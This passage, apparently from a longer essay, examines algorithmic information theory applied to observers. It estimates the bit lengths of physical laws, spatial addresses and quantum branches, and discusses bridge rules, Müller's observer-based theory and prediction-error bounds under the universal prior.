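The size of the universe beyond what we can see has a larger effect. Hutter notes that inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the first fraction of a second, implies a total universe vastly larger than the visible part. Cosmologists measure inflation in *e-folds*. During each one, all distances grow by a factor of e, or about 2.718. It takes around 60 e-folds to explain why the visible universe is so uniform, and nobody knows how much longer inflation lasted. Another 60 would multiply the volume by (e^60)^3, or e^180,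 and

log2(e^180) = 180 × 1.443 = 260 bits.

This is more than twice Hutter's entire index. It applies to both coordinates and numbered lists, because the number of stars grows in proportion to volume if the larger universe is similar everywhere.

Finney predicts that the universe should not be much bigger than it must be for humans to exist. Each location in a larger universe takes more bits to specify, which lowers its weight. But a larger universe may also contain many more observers who share our experiences, so the prediction needs a further argument about how their weights add up.

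### How long are the laws?

We can judge whether an address is long or short by comparing it with the length of the laws of physics. Hutter estimates that length for the standard model of particle physics with gravity added. He thinks the equations fit on one line, and that together with the twenty or so constants they would fill a page. The axioms that define the symbols would fill a second page, and basic mathematics such as sets and real numbers would fill a third.

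Hutter warns that the three pages of axioms are probably inconsistent and that it isn't clear how to turn them into a program that simulates the universe. He guesses that a simple-minded C program would take ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes, which is 160,000 bits. The shortest program on a universal Turing machine might be only a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. He calls these numbers a "quick rule-of-thumb guess", and they aren't strict upper limits because nobody has written the program.

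In string theory, the choice of how the extra dimensions curl up takes the place of the constants, and physicists often quote 10^500 as the number of possible choices. If we could list them all, an index to one would take 1,661 bits. Describing the equations and the mathematics behind them would take additional bits.

The 500-bit figure that people attribute to Yudkowsky comes from *Complexity and Intelligence*. The essay imagines a machine that starts from our laws of physics and simulates the entire universe, including every region of space and every quantum branch. It puts the description length of all this at 500 bits, "or whatever the size of the true laws of physics" turns out to be. It gives no calculation, and later it describes a 400-bit program as being as compact as our own laws. The number looks like an illustration of how small the laws might be rather than an estimate.

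The constants alone could use up 500 bits. Stating a constant to one part in thirty million takes about 25 bits, so twenty of them would leave no bits for the equations. Physicists know some constants more accurately and others much less accurately, so the real figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The laws could still fit into 500 bits if a deeper theory determines the constants. People occasionally suggest figures as low as tens of bits, usually as a deliberately cautious minimum.

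The world program also includes the initial conditions, which none of these estimates counts separately. They add very few bits if Tegmark is right that the early universe was in a simple and highly symmetrical state, but they could add far more than everything else combined if the early universe had irregularities that no short rule produces.

The table shows how long three of the addresses are as a percentage of the length of the laws.

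| Address | Laws of 500 bits | Laws of 16,000 bits | Laws of 160,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of a person and a second (142 bits) | 28% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Coordinates to the metre and second (327 bits) | 65% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Coordinates at Planck resolution (820 bits) | 164% | 5% | 0.5% |

The address and the laws have comparable lengths if the laws take 500 bits, but on either of Hutter's estimates the address adds little. Hutter's estimates are rough, but they are based on what the program has to contain, whereas nobody has derived the 500-bit figure. The choice of machine adds to the uncertainty, since translating between two simple programming languages can take hundreds of bits, which might be enough to make the 327-bit address longer than the 500-bit laws.

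More inflation could also make the description lengths comparable. Each additional e-fold adds about 4.3 bits to the address, so the address would reach 16,000 bits after roughly 3,600 e-folds beyond the minimum. Observations neither support nor rule out that much inflation.

Finney comes closest to arguing in print that the two parts are of similar size. He describes a program that first generates a universe and then finds an observer in it, and he calls each part "relatively short". But Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* compares each part with a program that contains all the details of one observer. If a brain state takes around 10^16 bits to write out, such a program would need about that many. Laws of 160,000 bits and an address of 142 bits are both tiny in comparison, although the laws are more than a thousand times as long as the address. Finney's argument requires only that the sum be small,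 so it doesn't support the claim that the two parts are about equal.

Bits that make up a small percentage of the description can still greatly change a probability. Each bit halves the weight, so 142 bits divide it by about 6 × 10^42, whether the laws take 500 bits or 160,000. Hutter can still call the number of bits for the location tiny because he compares it with gains in predictive power. If a theory of a large universe needs 142 more bits than its rival to specify the location, it makes up the difference once it has correctly predicted 142 yes-or-no observations to which the rival gave even odds, and a camera can record that many in a fraction of a second.

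### The cost of quantum outcomes

None of the addresses so far specifies how chance events turned out. Specifying a quantum outcome of probability p adds log2(1/p) bits to the description, whether it is the only outcome that occurs or one of several that occur in different branches.

Suppose first that only one outcome occurs. If that outcome has probability p, it multiplies P(o), the probability of the observer's data, by p. The chance term in Hutter's sum, |log2 P(o)|, therefore grows by log2(1/p).

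Suppose instead that all the outcomes occur. The locator then has to specify which branch the observer is in. Because the branches' quantum weights add up to 1, Kraft's inequality guarantees a self-delimiting code that gives a branch of weight p a label of log2(1/p) bits, rounded up. An outcome with a weight of 1/1,024 therefore takes 10 bits. The alternative, with a weight of 1,023/1,024, needs only 0.0014 bits before rounding, but its label has to be at least 1 bit long. If the locator uses a single label for a whole series of measurements, rounding adds about a bit to the total instead of to each outcome.

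The two description lengths agree only if the locator's code uses the quantum weights. For example, 1,000 measurements, each with a 90 per cent chance of "up" and a 10 per cent chance of "down", have 2^1000 possible records. A locator that just numbers the records needs 1,000 bits for each. One that uses the weights needs about 469 bits for a typical record, with 900 ups and 100 downs, but more than 1,700 for a record with 500 of each.

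An observer with typical-looking records can describe them in 531 fewer bits by using the weights. The instructions for calculating the weights take fewer bits than this saves, since the wavefunction that the world program has already generated contains the information. The universal prior includes both kinds of locator, and experience favours the one that uses the weights. But this explains only why an observer with ordinary records should go on using the weights. Whether observers should have expected such records depends on the lengths of the two locators, which nobody has calculated.

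With Tegmark's symmetrical wavefunction, a locator can specify the branch instead of the place without changing the total number of bits. The wavefunction contains branches with the Earth in any position, so a locator could always use the same cubic metre and vary only the branch. This saves the 268 bits that specify a place in the observable universe. But the branches in which the observer is in that cubic metre have a total weight about 2^268 times smaller than those in which she is anywhere in the region, so it takes 268 more bits to pick one out.

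### How many chance events there are

Specifying the outcomes of chance events could easily take more bits than specifying the laws. Finney mentions the race between sperm cells as one of the random events that created each of us. If quantum noise ultimately determines which of 200 million sperm fertilises an egg, specifying the outcome takes about 28 bits per conception. Fewer than 600 conceptions in a person's ancestry would then take as many bits as Hutter's 16,000 for the laws. It isn't certain that the noise in such a race comes from quantum events, but quantum events have had billions of years to affect the history of life.

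*Complexity and Intelligence* gives a much higher estimate. It claims that locating the Earth among all the quantum branches takes about as much information as listing the positions of all its atoms. The Earth has around 10^50 atoms, so even one bit per atom would come to about 10^50 bits.

That is the number of bits needed to specify the Earth exactly, but a locator only has to produce one observer's data. Many branches differ in ways that she never notices, such as the position of an atom deep underground, and the locator doesn't have to distinguish between them. The number of bits it needs depends on the combined weight of all the branches that contain her data. A program can also list the data in full, so for a brain state of 10^16 bits, the laws, place and branch together need not take more than about 10^16 bits.

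Whether an observer's location takes about as many bits as the laws therefore depends on what we include in it. A position in space and time probably takes far fewer bits than the laws. If the location also includes a quantum branch, it probably takes far more. Someone who thinks measurements have only one outcome would count the bits that specify the branch as noise rather than as part of the location.

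Finney saw the number of branches as a serious objection to the many-worlds interpretation, which he credits to Wei Dai. The program that locates an observer would go from small to enormous, so each observer would get almost no weight from a many-worlds universe. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of quantum events, but the number of bits needed to locate an observer grows only in proportion to the events. Finney is therefore wrong to say that the information needed becomes exponentially greater, though the number of bits is still enormous.

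He recognised that true randomness doesn't help, because a program for a universe with random collapses would have to include all the random results. A pseudo-random number generator would help, because it is a short program whose output only looks random. It starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always leads to the same results. Schmidhuber also suspected that apparent quantum randomness comes from a short program, and Hutter agrees that finding it would shorten our theories significantly and let us predict every quantum event. Finney found the consequences strange. Everything that has happened, including our births, would follow from a seed fixed before the big bang, and we would be among the few possible people whom a short seed produces.

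The objection to many worlds is weaker than it looks, because it considers each observer separately. Suppose that a many-worlds universe has a program of L bits and that its observers are affected by a million quantum events, each with two equally weighted outcomes. Each of the 2^1,000,000 branches then has a weight of only 2^(−L−1,000,000), but together they have a weight of 2^(−L). If a generator takes g extra bits and has a 200-bit seed, each of its 2^200 histories has a much larger weight, 2^(−L−g−200), but together they have only 2^(−L−g). So if observers are about equally common in both sets of histories, someone who hasn't yet looked at any quantum results should think she is 2^g times as likely to be in the many-worlds universe.

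The observer's data could change this result completely. If a short generator reproduced a thousand recorded measurements, each with even odds, it would save a thousand bits, less the length of the generator and its seed. Nobody has found such a generator.

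## What the locator must say, and whether it can be separated from the world

An address specifies a region of the universe, but an observer's data are a string of bits, and one could read many different strings from the same region. Hutter's video camera example shows how much the locator must still specify after it has identified the right cubic metre.

### From a camera's place to a string of bits

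Suppose the world program prints the position of every particle at every moment. Most of a camera's particles belong to the casing, the lens and the battery, but the picture forms on the sensor, a thin piece of silicon with a grid of light-sensitive pixels. Suppose the grid has 4,000 columns and 3,000 rows, and each pixel is about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Locating the corner of the sensor within a cubic metre, to the width of a pixel, takes 20 halvings in each of three directions, or 60 bits. The locator must also specify how the grid is turned. An error of one part in 4,000 would lead to the wrong pixel by the far end of a row, so each of the three angles takes about 15 bits.

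The locator then has to turn each pixel into a number. Light knocks electrons loose in the silicon, and each pixel collects them for a fraction of a second. A list of particles doesn't include brightness, but the locator could count the electrons and protons in each pixel and take the difference to get the electric charge. It must also specify how much charge corresponds to one step of brightness, how many steps there are, and whether a larger number means more light or less.

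These numbers must be read in some order. A rule can start at any of the four corners and run along the rows or down the columns, which gives eight regular orders, so three bits are enough to specify one. Twelve million pixels have about 2^265,000,000 possible orders, so specifying an arbitrary one takes about 265 million bits. The picture itself takes only 144 million bits, at 12 bits per pixel. The locator can be short only because the pixels form a grid that a short rule can run through.

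A different locator could skip most of this by reading the camera's memory card. The camera's electronics have already measured the charge, put the numbers in order and stored them as bits, so the locator only has to find the file and specify which kind of memory cell stands for a 1. But it would print a different string, because cameras correct the colours and compress the picture before saving it. In Hutter's scheme, a pair of programs is acceptable only if it prints the observer's record exactly, so if the record is the file on the card, the locator has to print that file.

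People don't have such a file. Leuenberger took a person's data to be a sequence of brain states, but there are many ways to write a brain state as a string. Müller proves a theorem that limits how much this matters. It covers any two encodings that a computer can translate into each other bit by bit, such as an encoding and the one that swaps its 0s and 1s. Re-encoding the data has the same effect as switching to a universal machine that translates its output before printing it, so both encodings give the same family of universal priors, one for each machine. The choice of encoding is therefore no more arbitrary than the choice of machine. On any one machine, though, a new encoding can change a description length by up to the number of bits needed to specify the translation.

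### Bridge rules

The instructions that turn charges into numbers are an example of a *bridge rule*. Any theory that predicts observations needs one, because the laws of physics describe things like fields and particles, while the data are things like the brightness of a pixel or, for a person, a patch of red on the left. Scientists can usually leave the rule unstated because they have similar eyes and know how their instruments work.

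Information can move between the laws and the bridge rule. Imagine a closed belt that carries 1,000 tiles, each black or white, past an observer at one tile per second. She has two sensors side by side, so each tile reaches the second sensor one second after the first. Each sensor sends her a 0 or a 1. For ten minutes, the second sensor always sends the opposite of what the first one sent a second earlier. She can explain this in two ways:

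| | Law | Bridge rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tiles | Tiles never change | The first sensor sends 1 for white, and the second sends 1 for black |
| Changing tiles | A tile changes shade whenever it passes from the first sensor to the second | Both sensors send 1 for white |

The theory of fixed tiles has a simpler law but a more complex bridge rule than the theory of changing tiles. Both fit everything she has seen, and their total lengths may be almost the same. But after 1,000 seconds, when the belt has gone all the way round, the first sensor will repeat its original sequence if the tiles are fixed and send the opposite sequence if they change. An observer who had assumed that both sensors work alike would have considered only the changing tiles. If the sequence then repeated, she would have to invent another law that changes the tiles back.

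Bridge rules therefore have to be part of the hypothesis, and their length has to count. If it didn't, we could hypothesize that the universe is a single pebble. The pebble's atoms are always vibrating, and a complicated enough rule could match each of its successive states with one of your successive experiences. But such a rule would have to list the experiences one by one, so it would be about as long as the data. The opposite mistake is to insist on an extremely simple bridge, such as "whatever exists is what the observer experiences". The world would then consist of patches of colour and snatches of sound, and the world program itself would have to produce them in the right order. Adding the length of the bridge rules to the length of the world program avoids both mistakes, because shortening one part helps only if it lengthens the other by less.

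Each candidate physics needs its own bridge rule. A rule that counts electrons, for example, is useless if the world program prints a wavefunction. The bridge rule therefore can't be fixed before searching for the physics, and anyone who is uncertain about the physics has to be uncertain about the bridge rule as well.

Solomonoff induction appears to have one fixed bridge rule: the nth bit the program prints is the nth bit of the data. Any other bridge rule has to be part of the program. One objection is that this arrangement is "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The programs can describe where the data come from, but not the reasoner's own calculations as a process in the same world. An exact Solomonoff reasoner couldn't exist in a computable world, because no computer can calculate the universal prior.

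A program with a locator partly answers this objection, since it identifies the physical object that the data come from. That is enough for a camera, which only records. A person's brain both stores the data and draws conclusions from them, so a head injury may change what she sees and also how well she reasons about it. A world program and a locator can predict the change in her data, but the method that weighs those programs assumes that her reasoning remains undamaged.

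### Why expect a world in the program?

By definition, the universal prior counts every program whose output begins with the observer's data, whether or not the program generates a world. The discussion so far has assumed that the shortest such program does generate one.

In his *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney strongly suspects that most of an observer's weight comes from programs that create a universe and then select her, because physics and an address take far fewer bits than a program with all her details hard-wired into it. The chance events that shaped her reduce this advantage, but they would eliminate it only if her data had almost no regularities that physics could explain.

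A program could also generate only part of a universe, such as one room with the observer in it. That would take far less computing, but the universal prior depends only on a program's length, not its running time. The program for the room can be longer than one for the whole universe because it has to list the furniture, while the larger simulation can start from a simple state and let the furniture arise, although its program still has to specify the relevant chance events.

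Finney's argument has a gap, because it compares only the programs that people have thought of. Suppose someone knew only two ways to print the first ten billion digits of π, which were to list them or to calculate the perimeters of polygons with more and more sides. The polygon program is shorter than the list, but she couldn't conclude that the shortest program uses polygons, since it might sum a series instead. Similarly, physics plus a locator is much shorter than a list of the data, but some third method that nobody has thought of may be shorter still.

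The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction shows that if a computable process generates the data, the predictions will approach the probabilities given by that process. The theorem doesn't constrain how the programs reach those predictions, so a program that printed the right bits without representing a planet or a person would satisfy it just as well. It therefore doesn't support the argument that, because we really are observers in an external world and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth, its best programs must contain that world. That argument also comes close to assuming its conclusion.

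The best reason to expect the program to contain a world is that physics is the shortest account anyone has found of so much data. This is good evidence, because people have looked hard for short accounts. But it is stronger evidence that the program contains something like our physics than that it contains a separate locator.

### Does the program divide in two?

A universal machine of the usual kind reads its program from an input tape, does its calculations on a work tape and prints the result on an output tape. Hutter's two-part picture assumes that one stretch of the program on the input tape describes the world and another describes how to extract an observer's data. It also assumes that the machine builds the world on the work tape and then copies the data out of it.

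A program could build a world and extract an observer's data from it without dividing into a world program and a locator. Comparisons between observers depend on this division. When it holds, two people in the same universe share a world program, so any difference in program length comes from their locators. But if each person's shortest program mixes the two jobs, there may be no common part to subtract.

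Mixing the locator with the world program can save bits, because the same bits can both describe the world and locate the observer. Suppose the world program has 16,000 bits, and the locator is a 142-bit number assigned to one second of one person's life. Instead of containing that number, a program could copy the last 142 bits of the world program. If the instruction to do this takes 30 bits, the person whose number happens to match has a description 112 bits shorter. This advantage comes entirely from the language in which the world program is written, not from anything about her or her surroundings.

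The same trick hardly ever works with coordinates, because an address copied from the world program would almost certainly point to empty space. An address to the nearest metre and second has 327 bits, and even if every planet on Hutter's list had seven billion inhabitants, their lifetimes would occupy only about one address in 2^185.

In both versions, the program can still be cut into a world part and a short instruction. But the locator's length now depends on the exact text of the world program, so nobody could work it out from the universe alone. The world program and the locator could also be mixed more thoroughly, for instance by sharing routines for arithmetic and geometry.

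There is a limit to how much mixing can save. Let p be a tangled program that builds a world u on the work tape and prints the data o. Suppose that r extra bits are enough to say how to read u off the work tape. Then p and these extra bits produce both the world and the data, so

K(u, o) ≤ Length(p) + r + a constant.

By the rule for pairs mentioned earlier,

K(u, o) = K(u) + K(o, given the shortest program for u) + a constant.

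The right-hand side of the second equation is the length of a program divided into two parts. So for any tangled program that builds a world, there is a divided program that is longer by at most r bits plus a constant. If the world is easy to recognise on the work tape and the assumption about the work tape is true, then the assumption about the input tape is almost true.

In this result, the second part of the program can read the text of the first. Hutter's locator can read only the universe that the world program prints, but it can recover a shortest program for that universe if the universe has a finite history. The locator must include the length of such a program in bits, 16,000, and this number takes 20 bits to encode. It can then run all programs of that length side by side until one of them prints the universe.

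The constants could still be hundreds of bits, so this result can't settle whether one person's locator is three bits shorter than her neighbour's.

Even a divided program leaves some freedom about what belongs to the world and what belongs to the locator. A programmer could put the origin of the world program's coordinates at the camera, so that the camera's address is zero. But suppose the initial conditions follow a simple rule about distances from some special point. The world program then has to specify where that point is relative to the camera, which takes about as many bits as the camera's address did before. The total stays about the same, so minimising it doesn't determine which description of the world is right. The length of a location is definite only once we have chosen a description of the world as well as a machine.

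### Starting from experience

These questions about dividing the program matter less if we apply the universal prior directly to experiences. We can encode an observer's *subjective state*, meaning everything she experiences at one moment, as a string. The state's weight is then the total weight of all programs that print it, whether or not they have a part that describes a world.

Ordinary reasoning with the universal prior goes from the claim that the simplest explanation of someone's experience is an external universe with her in it to the conclusion that this universe is real. The solipsistic version leaves out that conclusion. It takes the probabilities of experiences as basic and assigns none to worlds, or even to centered worlds. In practice, the weights may be exactly the same, since a universe and a locator may still be the shortest way to describe an experience. But if the shortest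 program turned out to do something else, that would be consistent with the solipsistic version, whereas Hutter would have to give up the idea that the program describes a world and a place in it.

Some versions also make claims about what exists. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney assumes that only information objects exist. They include numbers, universes, computer programs and moments of experience, and the universal prior gives each a weight. He says that you are more likely to be an object with a high weight, and admits that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3. He replies that we must consider only objects of a similar nature and complexity to ourselves. Without this restriction, the number 3 would have a much higher weight than any person, because its description is far shorter. The restriction doesn't follow from the universal prior, so it needs a separate justification.

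We can use the universal prior for prediction without accepting Finney's ontology. We need only assume that some computable process produces our data. This assumption is compatible with the existence of ordinary physical objects, and with the view that nobody has merely possible experiences.

A prior over single moments is also not enough for prediction. It can give a weight to the experience of watching a kettle boil, but you can't tell from that weight whether you will have that experience next. A theory of prediction has to link each state to its successors, and Müller's theory starts from this link.

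### How an external world could appear

Müller uses the universal prior to give objective chances, not degrees of belief. In his example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall next, even if it is too simple to believe anything. Its state includes all the information in its nervous system, and this information determines the chance.

In the version of the theory that he works out, an observer in state x always moves to x0 or x1. Her state grows by one bit at a time, and she never forgets anything. The chance that the next bit is a 1 is

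M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

The formula divides by this sum rather than by M(x) because some programs print x and then never print another bit. The probabilities also depend on the choice of machine. Müller doesn't try to find the correct machine, and counts as predictions only the results that hold for all machines. Just as quantum theory replaced Newton's definite outcomes with probabilities, his theory replaces a single set of probabilities with an infinite family, so it gives no definite probability for many particular events.

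Regularities tend to persist for every machine. Suppose a computer program can check each of the observer's states for some property, such as having at least 90 per cent 1s, and that a state with the property can always be followed by another one with it. If all her states so far have had the property, the chance that the next one lacks it tends to zero as the run gets longer.

This can't settle everything, because some regularities conflict. In a kind of puzzle made famous by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, "the last bit is a 1" and "the last bit is a 1 until step N, and a 0 afterwards" agree about every state up to step N. Müller answers that the result is about long runs, and that simple regularities become stable sooner. If N has a long description, the rule that mentions it becomes stable only long after step N, and only if the bits have switched.

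His main theorem is about whole laws. Let μ be a computable law that gives a probability for each possible next bit, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. The proof has three steps:

1. The universal prior includes the program for μ, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives to x.
2. If μ generates an endless sequence, then with probability 1 the predictions of the universal prior approach those of μ. This is Solomonoff's convergence theorem.
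3. The sequences on which this happens therefore have a total probability of 1 under μ, and of at least 2^(−K(μ)) under the universal prior.

So the chance that the observer's future comes to follow the law μ is at least 2^(−K(μ)). Roughly, if we feed the machine random bits, they may begin with the program for μ, and from then on the machine follows that law. The law can be simple even if the data are not, as in Tegmark's example of Angélica and the silver atoms.

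The observer introduces an external world as a way of making predictions. Once her future follows μ, it follows the output of a short program that computes something from random bits. She can't calculate the universal prior, but she can model this computation, which she will call her world, and use the model to predict what she will see. A "locator function" reads her own state from the state of the computation, as Hutter's locator does. The computation starts in a simple state and tends to become more complicated, so if she works backwards, she will find simpler and simpler conditions, and eventually a beginning that she might call a big bang.

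The observer needn't expect to find tapes or binary digits in this world, since very different kinds of computer can carry out the same computation. Several computations may also predict her data equally well. Müller compares this to physicists' freedom to choose coordinates and conjectures that only a limited number of the simplest descriptions exist.

### What the derivation assumes

The theorem gives each law a minimum chance, which is 2^(−16,000) for a law with a 16,000-bit program, but it doesn't guarantee that observers will find themselves in a universe like ours. Müller doesn't know whether an observer's future is certain to settle down to some computable law, but he assumes for the rest of his argument that it does. He thinks some weaker form of the claim is probably always true, because regularities that persist ought to fit together into a single law. He also suggests that an observer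 who lost most of her memory would in effect start again and get another chance to settle down, but this depends on a theory of forgetting that he hasn't yet formulated.

The minimum chance is highest for the simplest laws, which include those that produce endless zeros or endless coin tosses. A person who saw only coin tosses would live under a simple, computable, probabilistic law, but she would hardly say she had discovered an external world. So the theorem may explain why there are simple laws at all, but it doesn't explain why those laws produce stars or other people. Müller accepts that the form of the laws is contingent.

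The theory also needs bits to specify a location. A law for Alice's data has to describe the physics and pick out what she observes, so K(μ) includes the bits that Hutter would put in her locator, though not as a separate item. They do appear separately when the theory is applied to other observers.

### Locating somebody else

If an observer's state fixes her chances, it isn't obvious that two observers should share a world. Suppose Alice has found laws that describe her world, and she meets Bob. She can use a second locator function to read Bob's state from the same computation. Her laws then give probabilities for what will happen to the Bob she sees. But Bob's own chances come from the universal prior applied to his state, and the two sets of probabilities might differ. For example, Alice might be almost certain to see Bob watching the sun rise tomorrow, while Bob has little chance of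 experiencing a sunrise.

Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities almost always converge as Bob's state grows, assuming that it never stops growing and that he never loses a bit of it. The proof applies Solomonoff's theorem. Alice's laws and Bob's locator together form a computable process, and the universal prior's predictions become accurate for any such process given enough of its output.

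Before Bob has enough data, the probabilities can be very different. Müller then calls the Bob whom Alice sees a "probabilistic zombie", because his behaviour is a poor guide to any observer's actual chances. Müller argues, without a full proof, that this happens if Bob's state has a much shorter description than the laws of Alice's world and Bob's location combined. A program that prints Bob's state and continues in some arbitrary way would then be shorter than one that generates Alice's world and locates Bob in it, so the shorter program would mostly determine Bob's chances.

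The description lengths from the previous section put the threshold at roughly two kilobytes, with 16,000 bits for the laws and 327 bits for the address. An observer whose state takes much less than that to describe would be a probabilistic zombie. A human brain state of 10^16 bits is far above the threshold, even if most of it is compressible. The bridge rule that extracts Bob's state from his brain would raise the threshold, but it would have to be extraordinarily long to put Bob below it.

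The assumption that Bob's state grows forever causes more trouble. In Müller's example, a meteorite has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Bob. If it does, his locator function no longer has any input, and there is no single natural way to extend it. Alice sees that Bob has died, but the formula for Bob's own chances always gives his state a successor, so it implies that his experience continues in some form that Alice's world no longer determines. Müller calls this "subjective immortality" and suspects that the details depend on the missing account of forgetting, since a meteorite would presumably erase a lot of memory. A locator for Hutter's camera has a similar problem if someone crushes the camera. The locator could go on measuring charges in the fragments, print zeros or stop. All of these fit the record up to that moment, so the data can't show which is right.

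## How sense data identifies a location

An observer's recorded data rules out every locator that has already printed a wrong bit, although it doesn't determine what a locator will print next. She can therefore work out her location by elimination, as long as other positions would have given her different data.

### What the laws leave open

An observer can't deduce her position from the laws of physics alone, because the same laws hold at every position. Any argument from the laws that she is at position A would prove equally well that she is at position B if we replaced A with B throughout. Adding the initial conditions gives her the equivalent of a perfect map, but as Hutter points out, the map doesn't help until she knows where she is on it.

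Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, propose a way to get first-person probabilities from a theory's third-person ones. Their method starts from a description D of everything an observer believes about herself and her surroundings. The probability that she will experience an event E is then

p(E|D) = p(E, D) / p(D).

The formula works whenever the theory gives D some probability, even if it is unlikely that anybody fitting D exists.

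The same kind of calculation compares two positions, A and B, within a known world. By Bayes's rule,

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × P(data at A) / P(data at B).

If both positions would give the same data, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An astronomer who measures the charge of the electron would get the same result in any galaxy, so she learns about the laws of physics but not about which galaxy she is in. The pattern of stars in her sky does help locate her, because it would look different from somewhere else.

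When the observer is also unsure about the world, each hypothesis is a pair of a world and a location in it. The well-known *Sleeping Beauty* puzzle has this form. Experimenters put a volunteer to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) represents her state on waking as a pair, in which one part describes the world and the other gives the day. As in Hutter's scheme, a single wrong bit refutes the whole pair, whether the mistake is in the world or the location. The 2024 paper notes that philosophers have tended to treat the two parts as fundamentally different, but the difference doesn't affect elimination.

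### Finding one position among a million

Suppose an observer knows the laws and the initial conditions, and can calculate what she would see at each of 2^20 (about a million) positions. Each position has its own stream of bits, which follows from the laws but looks like an independent series of coin tosses.

A wrong position has a 1/2 chance of matching her first bit, a 1/4 chance of matching the first two, and a 2^(−n) chance of matching the first n. So after n bits, an average of (2^20 − 1)/2^n wrong positions still fit. If she starts by giving every position the same probability, the ones that still fit share the probability equally.

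| Bits seen | Wrong positions left, on average | Average probability of the true position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32 | 3% |
| 20 | 1 | 63% |
| 25 | 0.03 | 98% |
| 30 | 0.001 | 99.95% |

In Twenty Questions, 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one of about a million things, because a good player chooses questions that split the remaining possibilities in half. The observer can't choose her bits. Each bit splits the positions roughly in half while many are left, but when only two are left, there is an even chance that both have the same next bit, which then can't distinguish them. She therefore needs about ten more bits to be nearly certain.

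She also needs more data if some of it is uninformative. If half the bits are the same at every position, she needs 40 bits to get 20 useful ones. If the streams differ but nine bits in ten are 1s in each stream, each bit carries on average only 0.469 bits of information, and she needs about 43 bits to reduce the wrong positions to one. Faulty senses also increase the amount she needs. If she misreads one bit in ten, a mismatch makes a position nine times less likely relative to one that matches, rather than eliminating it. She then needs about 38 bits before the true position is typically as probable as all the others together.

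The universal prior gives a position with an address of L bits a weight of about 2^(−L), so shorter addresses get more weight. The wrong addresses have a total weight of at most 1, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of fitting n random-looking bits. The expected total weight of the wrong addresses that still fit is therefore at most 2^(−n). After L bits of data, this is no more than the weight of the true address, and after L + 10 bits it is less than a thousandth of it. An observer therefore needs about as many informative bits to identify her location as her address contains, however many other positions there are.

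### When the laws are unknown too

A *one-dimensional cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, that all update together in steps. A cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three bits have eight combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Suppose the row has 2^20 cells, with its ends joined so that every cell has two neighbours, and starts in a random-looking pattern that the observer knows. She watches one column, meaning the successive values of a single cell, but she doesn't know which column or which rule applies.

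The rule takes 8 bits to specify and the column takes 20, so there are 2^28 possible pairs. If the columns look independent for every rule, about one wrong pair on average will fit 28 bits of data, and about 0.001 will fit 38 bits. The location takes more bits than the law only because this law is so short. In Hutter's estimates for real physics, an address in space and time is a small part of the total. The example also leaves out the initial conditions. If the observer didn't know the starting row and it had no pattern, describing it would take over a million bits.

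She has to find the rule and her column together. After 20 bits, each wrong rule has, on average, one column that fits the data. About 160 of the 255 wrong rules have at least one, so she has learned very little about the rule or her location separately. She can identify both with the next ten or twenty bits. Real scientists, by contrast, can learn the laws without knowing exactly where they are, because many of their experiments would give the same results anywhere.

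These figures assume that the columns look independent, which is only roughly true of most automata. Two rules that differ in one of their eight entries give the same column until that entry is used. Under the rule that leaves every cell unchanged, a column repeats its first bit forever, so the first bit eliminates about half the columns and later bits eliminate none.

The assumption can fail when the pattern is symmetric. Suppose the starting row repeats every 1,024 cells. Two cells 1,024 apart then have the same value and matching neighbours, so any rule gives them the same new value, and this repeats at every later step. Each column has 1,023 exact duplicates, so the data can reveal only 10 of the 20 bits in the observer's address.

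Symmetry can also prevent an observer from identifying the law. Suppose the row starts with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Rules 30 and 86 in the standard list are mirror images, so an observer 50 columns to the right of the 1 under rule 30 sees the same bits as an observer 50 columns to the left of it under rule 86. Neither observer can tell which rule applies or which side of the 1 she is on, however much data she collects from her column.

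### The total surprise

We can measure how much worse a predictor does when it doesn't know its location. If the predictor assigns probability p to the bit that comes next, its *surprise* is log2(1/p) bits. The chance term in Hutter's sum uses the same measure.

For the observer with 2^20 equally likely positions, the probability of her record is the fraction of positions that fit it. Her total surprise is therefore 20 bits minus log2 of the number of positions left. Once only her own position is left, the total stays at 20 bits. While many positions remain, her guesses are close to coin tosses, so she can expect to make about ten mistakes in all. If she always guesses the bit that most of the remaining positions predict, she makes at most 20 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the positions.

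A similar result holds for a predictor that uses the universal prior M and knows neither the laws nor its location. Let the data be o1, o2, o3 and so on, and let (q, s) be a world program and a locator that together print them all. The derivation has three steps:

1. Each prediction is a ratio M(xb)/M(x), where b is the bit that follows the record x. When we multiply the ratios for successive bits together, everything cancels except M(o1...on), so the total surprise after n bits is log2(1/M(o1...on)).
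2. One of the programs that contribute to M consists of q, s and c further bits that pass the universe from q to s. M(o1...on) is therefore at least 2^(−Length(q) − Length(s) − c).
3. It follows that

total surprise ≤ Length(q) + Length(s) + c.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the limit holds however long the stream continues. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) states the same limit for any computable sequence, using the length of the shortest program for the process that generates it. The result here follows because q and s together form a program for the process that generates the stream.

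Suppose the predictor always guesses the more probable bit. When it is wrong, the actual bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so every mistake adds at least one bit of surprise. With 16,000 bits for the laws and 327 for an address to the nearest metre and second, the predictor makes at most 16,327 mistakes plus a constant, however long it runs. The address accounts for at most about 327 of these. Chernov and colleagues think this is the best one can expect from a stream of bits, since each observation can supply at most one bit of information about its source.

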